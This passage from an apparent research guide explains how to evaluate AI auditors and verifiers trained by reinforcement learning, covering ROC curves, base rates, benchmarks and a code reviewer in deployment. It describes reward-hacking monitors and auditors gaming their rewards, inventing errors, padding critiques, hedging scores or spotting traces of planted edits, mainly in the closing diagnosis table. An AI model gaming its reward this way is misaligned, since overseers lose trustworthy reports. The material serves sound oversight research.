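With λ at 0.5, a question on which people are 60% accurate has a weight of 1.2. The researchers subtract the group's mean from these rewards without dividing by the standard deviation, which preserves the weights. However, the method trains a solver and controls a measure of risk instead of a false-alarm rate.

*Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) offers some evidence that a verifier responds to such a penalty. When the researchers penalized their verifier more heavily for accepting wrong answers than for its other mistakes, the ratio they use to track these errors fell to about 0.6, but it stayed higher under equal penalties. They chose the heavier penalty in advance and did not adjust it towards a target.

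A trainer can also hold a target rate by moving the threshold on the auditor's score instead of changing its reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a probe as the monitor, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The researchers set the probe's threshold so that it flagged 5% of harmless outputs in a validation set. By default, the penalty to the solver for each flag was as large as the reward for a correct answer. The 5% rate holds only while the solver's outputs resemble the validation set. As the solver changes, the trainer would have to remeasure the rate and reset the threshold, which is much less work than retraining the monitor with a new penalty.

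## Testing whether the reward produced a useful auditor

A new reward can improve an auditor's ability to tell wrong solutions from right ones, or it can change only the auditor's flagging threshold, which is how suspicious a solution must look before the auditor flags it. A trainer who sees the auditor catch more errors after training needs to know which of these changed, because moving a threshold takes much less work than training a model.

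### Separating ability from willingness

The standard tool for this is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It plots recall against the false-alarm rate, the share of right solutions that the auditor flags, at every possible threshold. In the example of 1,000 solutions, the curve passes through four points:

- flagging nothing gives 0% recall and a false-alarm rate of 0%;
- flagging the bad-looking group gives 40% and 2.5%;
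- also flagging the doubtful group gives 85% and 28.75%;
- flagging everything gives 100% and 100%.

In the section on graded rewards, penalizing false alarms heavily produced an auditor that flags 100 solutions, and penalizing misses heavily produced one that flags 400. The second auditor catches more than twice as many errors, but both sort the solutions into the same three groups, so they lie on the same curve and differ only in their thresholds.

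An auditor with more ability has a higher curve. Suppose a new reward produces an auditor with 60% recall and a 15% false-alarm rate, while the cautious auditor has 40% recall. The new reward has added no ability, because the cautious auditor could reach 60% recall by also flagging a random 44% of the doubtful solutions, and its false-alarm rate would then be only 14.2%.

The area under the curve is the AUROC, used earlier to assess stated confidence. In the example it is 0.83, with ties counted as half. Moving the threshold does not change it.

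To draw the curve, the trainer needs a score for each solution, such as the auditor's stated probability of error. If the auditor gives only verdicts, the trainer can sample several per solution and use the share that flag an error, or vary how strict the instructions are. Trębacz and colleagues varied their reviewer's guidelines from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to reporting as many findings as possible. GPT-5.1-Codex had higher precision and recall than GPT-5, which a change of threshold alone would not normally achieve.

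Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness*, changed a verifier's willingness to report errors without any training. They compared its internal activity just before it caught an error with its activity just before it missed the same error. Adding the difference to Qwen3-8B's activity as it checked solutions reduced missed errors on MATH problems by up to a third. A similar adjustment toward leniency reduced wrongly rejected solutions by up to 57%. Applying either adjustment to every solution reduced one kind of mistake but increased the other.

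Their results on Hard2Verify, a set of model-written olympiad solutions described below, show why a single score can mislead.

| Verifier | Right solutions accepted | Flawed solutions with the first error located | F1 | Plain average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 90.5% | 19.0% | 31.4 | 54.8 |
| FARE-20B, fine-tuned from it | 76.2% | 28.5% | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| FARE-20B with selective adjustment | 81.0% | 37.3% | 51.1 | 59.2 |

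Fine-tuning raised the F1 score by ten points but lowered the plain average of the two rates. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is higher when the rates are closer together for the same average, so a lenient verifier can raise its score just by becoming stricter. The selective adjustment improved both rates. It used a small classifier to estimate whether each solution was right and made the verifier stricter or more lenient accordingly.

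### Comparing two rewards fairly

A fair comparison of two rewards starts from the same model and uses the same solutions, labels and training compute for both. The auditors should also get the same compute at test time. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) raised gpt-oss-20B's F1 score for judging individual steps from 59.7 to 70.9 just by changing its reasoning effort from low to high. A reward that happens to encourage longer reasoning could produce a similar gain, which the trainer might have obtained without changing the reward.

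The comparison should include the model as it was before reinforcement learning. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested models that diagnose failures in AI training runs. In a pilot, fine-tuning on 1,200 correct demonstrations raised the base model's score on hard cases from 0.311 to 0.785. The study then fixed the amount of reinforcement learning in advance and measured what it added to fine-tuning. The gain was 0.22 points on familiar cases (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points on unfamiliar ones (0.02 to 0.68). Comparing the final model only with the base model would have attributed almost all of the improvement to reinforcement learning.

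Each reward also needs several training runs with different random seeds, which the comparison of adaptive and fixed rewards by Agarwal and colleagues lacked. The trainer should report every run, choose thresholds and saved versions of the auditor on one set of solutions, and measure the results on another.

Whole ROC curves matter because two auditors' curves can cross. Suppose a second auditor has 55% recall at a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, but only 75% at 28.75%. Its AUROC is 0.80, lower than the first auditor's 0.83. A principal who can tolerate false alarms on at most 2.5% of correct solutions should still choose the second auditor, because it catches 110 of the 200 errors at that rate and the first catches 80. The principal should choose between them based on the false-alarm rate it can tolerate, and the curves show how much that choice depends on the threshold.

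### When errors are rare

Recall and the false-alarm rate each describe one kind of solution, so they don't depend directly on the base rate. Precision does. If π is the base rate, then

precision = recall × π / [recall × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π)]

The next table shows the example auditor's results for a solver that gets 20% of its solutions wrong and for one that gets 2% wrong, assuming the auditor's recall and false-alarm rate stay the same.

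| Groups flagged | Precision at 20% | Precision at 2% | Accuracy at 20% | Accuracy at 2% | MCC at 20% | MCC at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 80% | 98% | 0 | 0 |
| Bad | 80% | 24.6% | 86% | 96.4% | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Bad and doubtful | 42.5% | 5.7% | 74% | 71.5% | 0.46 | 0.17 |

An auditor that flags both groups catches 85% of errors at either base rate. But at the 2% base rate, about 94 of every 100 flags are false alarms. To keep its precision at 42.5%, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 28.75% to about 2.3%.

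Accuracy is highest at the 2% base rate for the auditor that flags nothing. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which Kenton and colleagues used to track their judge, avoids this. It is the correlation between verdicts and the truth when both are coded as 0 or 1. If φ is the share of solutions that the auditor flags, the formula given earlier becomes

MCC = (recall − false-alarm rate) × √[π(1 − π) / (φ(1 − φ))]

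If the auditor flags everything or nothing, the formula divides zero by zero, and the usual convention is to set the MCC to 0.

The MCC is preferable to accuracy when right and wrong solutions are not close to equally common and the trainer wants one number that reflects all four outcomes. However, the same auditor scores 0.50 at one base rate and 0.30 at the other, so MCCs from test sets with different base rates are not comparable. The MCC also ignores how bad a miss or a false alarm is for the principal. A trainer who knows this should calculate the principal's value directly.

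Rare errors also make recall hard to measure. Among 1,000 solutions with a 2% base rate, only 20 are wrong, and a measured recall of 40% is typically off by about 11 percentage points. The trainer can measure recall on a set with many more wrong solutions, measure the false-alarm rate on a large set of correct ones, then use the formula to calculate precision at the base rate expected in use.

### Errors that nobody planted

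Planted errors make it easy to test recall, but an auditor may detect the edit instead of the error. To check for this, the model that planted the errors can also rewrite lines of correct solutions without changing their meaning. Suppose the auditor flags 80% of solutions with planted errors, 45% of correct solutions with harmless rewrites and 10% of unedited correct solutions. Much of its apparent skill at finding errors would then come from recognising rewritten text.

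The more important test uses errors that solvers or people made on their own. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) collected 100 mathematics papers, containing 109 known errors, whose authors had later corrected a specific lemma, theorem or proposition. It compared two ways of using GPT-5.4 mini as a verifier without further training. In one, the model checked the paper directly. In the other, it rewrote each proof as short modules with explicit premises and conclusions, then checked each module separately. The modular method found more of the known errors and raised fewer objections that matched none of them, but both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight runs.

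An objection that matches no known error may still be correct, because a paper may contain errors that nobody has reported. Suppose a verifier makes five objections to a paper. One matches the known error, two identify real but unreported errors, and two are mistaken. Its measured precision is 20%, but its true precision is 60%. Measured precision is therefore a lower bound on true precision. Recall is limited in a different way, because it covers only errors that someone has already found.

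To measure precision directly, Barkallah and colleagues also used referees' reports on AI-written proofs of research problems. They kept 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, containing 24 errors in total. In a single run, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors by direct checking, with a precision of 76%. The modular method found 66%, about three more errors, with a precision of 77%.

### Whether the auditor found the real error

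An auditor can reject a flawed solution for a reason unrelated to the flaw. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested for this with solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts had checked the solutions and described the errors. Models had made some of these errors naturally, and people or models had introduced the others. Each tested model gave a verdict and described any error it found, and another model compared this description with the expert's.

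On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts were about as good as those of Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but it identified the actual error less often, a difference that a test of verdicts alone would have missed. On arguments about Python programs, the best model had an F1 score of 0.970 for its verdicts and named the flaw in 76.8% of flawed arguments. These are different measures, so they can be compared only roughly.

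The arguments in the hardest set reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons, as an auditor rewarded only for its verdicts may do. The best model identified the flaw in 40.1% of these arguments, compared with a human baseline of 26.4%. The low human figure suggests that experts often disagree about how to describe such a flaw, so some of the models' failures may be cases where they described the same flaw differently.

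Hard2Verify is a stricter test because the auditor must locate the error. Pandit and colleagues had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions to 80 recent competition problems, most of which require a proof. Mathematicians then labelled all 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, which took more than 500 hours. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier wrong step.

The table covers verifiers that labelled every step. A verifier rejects a solution if it marks any step as wrong, and it locates the error if the first step it marks is the first wrong one. The last column is calculated here from the published averages.

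| Verifier | Right solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | First error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 93.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 90.5% | 51.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 90.5% | 77.2% | 42.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.6% | 58.9% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.6% | 16.5% | 3.8% |

GPT-5 rejected 148 of the 158 flawed solutions but located the first error in only 107 of those 148. In some of the other 41, it may have detected a later consequence of the error. Weak verifiers mostly failed by accepting nearly everything. In a separate comparison of three solvers, every verifier caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily, so an auditor should be tested on the solver it will check.

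The high share of wrong solutions in this set inflates precision. GPT-5's rejections were correct 96% of the time, but it also rejected six of the 42 correct solutions, a false-alarm rate of 14%. If only 2% of solutions were wrong, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 12%.

Newer models find more wrong steps when they can try repeatedly. When Barkallah and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it, both of their methods found around 90% of the wrong steps, but the modular method flagged 28% fewer correct steps than the other. Combining runs also makes the verifier stricter, so the researchers compared precision and recall at each number of runs.

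Auditors can also be tested on solutions that reach the right answer through a flawed derivation. *PRIME* (Wang, Guo et al., 2026) had experts label solutions to university-level problems in science and engineering. CompassVerifier, a model built to check answers, judged 73.3% of all the solutions correctly, but only 4.7% of those with a right answer and a flawed derivation. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 81.6% and 45.9%. The set is unusually hard for GPT-OSS-120B because the researchers kept only solutions on which it gave inconsistent verdicts.

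They also checked whether the test predicts usefulness by training solvers with five different verifiers supplying part of the reward. Verifiers that scored higher on the test generally produced better solvers. Five is a small sample, but a trainer who wants an auditor to help train solvers could run the same kind of check.

### Evidence from deployment

OpenAI's code reviewer is the best-documented case of an auditor in daily use. Trębacz and colleagues put precision ahead of recall and note that even a correct comment can have negative value if it concerns a trivial style issue. By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external code changes a day. Over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive.

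The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's cloud coding agent. If it left exactly one comment on each of those, then at the 46% revision rate given earlier, developers would revise about 17 of every 100 changes. Another 19 would get a comment that led to no revision, and 64 would get no comment. These figures give some idea of the reviewer's precision, but they don't show how many errors it missed in the 64.

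Later bug fixes offer some evidence of how often the auditor misses errors. Trębacz and colleagues report fewer cases in which accepted changes needed a follow-up fix, though they give no figures, and other improvements could have contributed. They also warn that teams may come to treat a clean review as a guarantee. Misses would then do more harm, because developers would check less for themselves. Reviewing a random sample of the changes the auditor did not comment on would measure misses more directly.

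OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026), a vendor's account of its own review bot, describes a way to estimate both rates from ordinary work. A model lists every suggestion from the bot or from people and checks which ones appear in the final code. Precision is the share of the bot's suggestions that developers adopted, and recall is the bot's share of all adopted suggestions. This measure of recall leaves out errors that nobody noticed. It may also favour the bot, because the bot almost always reviews first and people have little reason to repeat what it has already pointed out.

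### Diagnosing a failed auditor

The way an auditor fails a test often points to a particular fault in the reward. Growing critique length can be mistaken for progress because, as *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* notes, long critiques usually get higher ratings for completeness. Comparing critiques with the same number of claims removes that advantage.

The table lists the section that explains each mechanism. If a repair changes the size of a payoff, the trainer must also deal with GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

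| Symptom | Likely cause in the reward | Confirming check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant silence | Errors have become too rare for flagging to pay ("Training the auditor while the solver also learns") | Add known errors and see whether the auditor's scores still separate right from wrong | If they do, lower the threshold or the false-alarm penalty; if not, return to an earlier version and train on a steady supply of errors |
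| Constant flagging | The catch reward is too large for a fallible judge, or most training solutions are wrong ("Obtaining the verdicts on which the reward depends"; "Paying one for a right verdict and nothing for a wrong one") | Measure the false-alarm rate on solutions that experts have confirmed as right | Correct for the judge's error rates, rebalance the data or raise the reward for a correct pass |
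| Invented errors | The reward depends on the verdict or on persuading the judge, whether or not the objection is true ("Learned rewards, where a model assesses the auditor's work") | Have experts grade new explanations, including objections to right solutions | Multiply the verdict reward by a grade for the explanation, or require a test that the program fails |
| Growing length | The judge favours long critiques ("Learned rewards, where a model assesses the auditor's work") | Compare catches and invented errors at an equal number of claims | Limit the length or charge for each false claim |
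| Hedged scores | A distance-based reward makes the middle score the safest ("Graded rewards for kinds of mistake, partial scores and confidence") | Look up the true scores of solutions that received 0.5; hedging is likely if most are 0 or 1 | Ask for a probability for each score and reward it with a proper scoring rule |
| Success on planted errors only | The reward pays for recognising traces of the inserting model ("Obtaining the verdicts on which the reward depends") | Compare recall on natural and planted errors at the same false-alarm rate, and test harmless rewrites | Train on natural errors, use several inserting models and include harmless rewrites labelled "right" |
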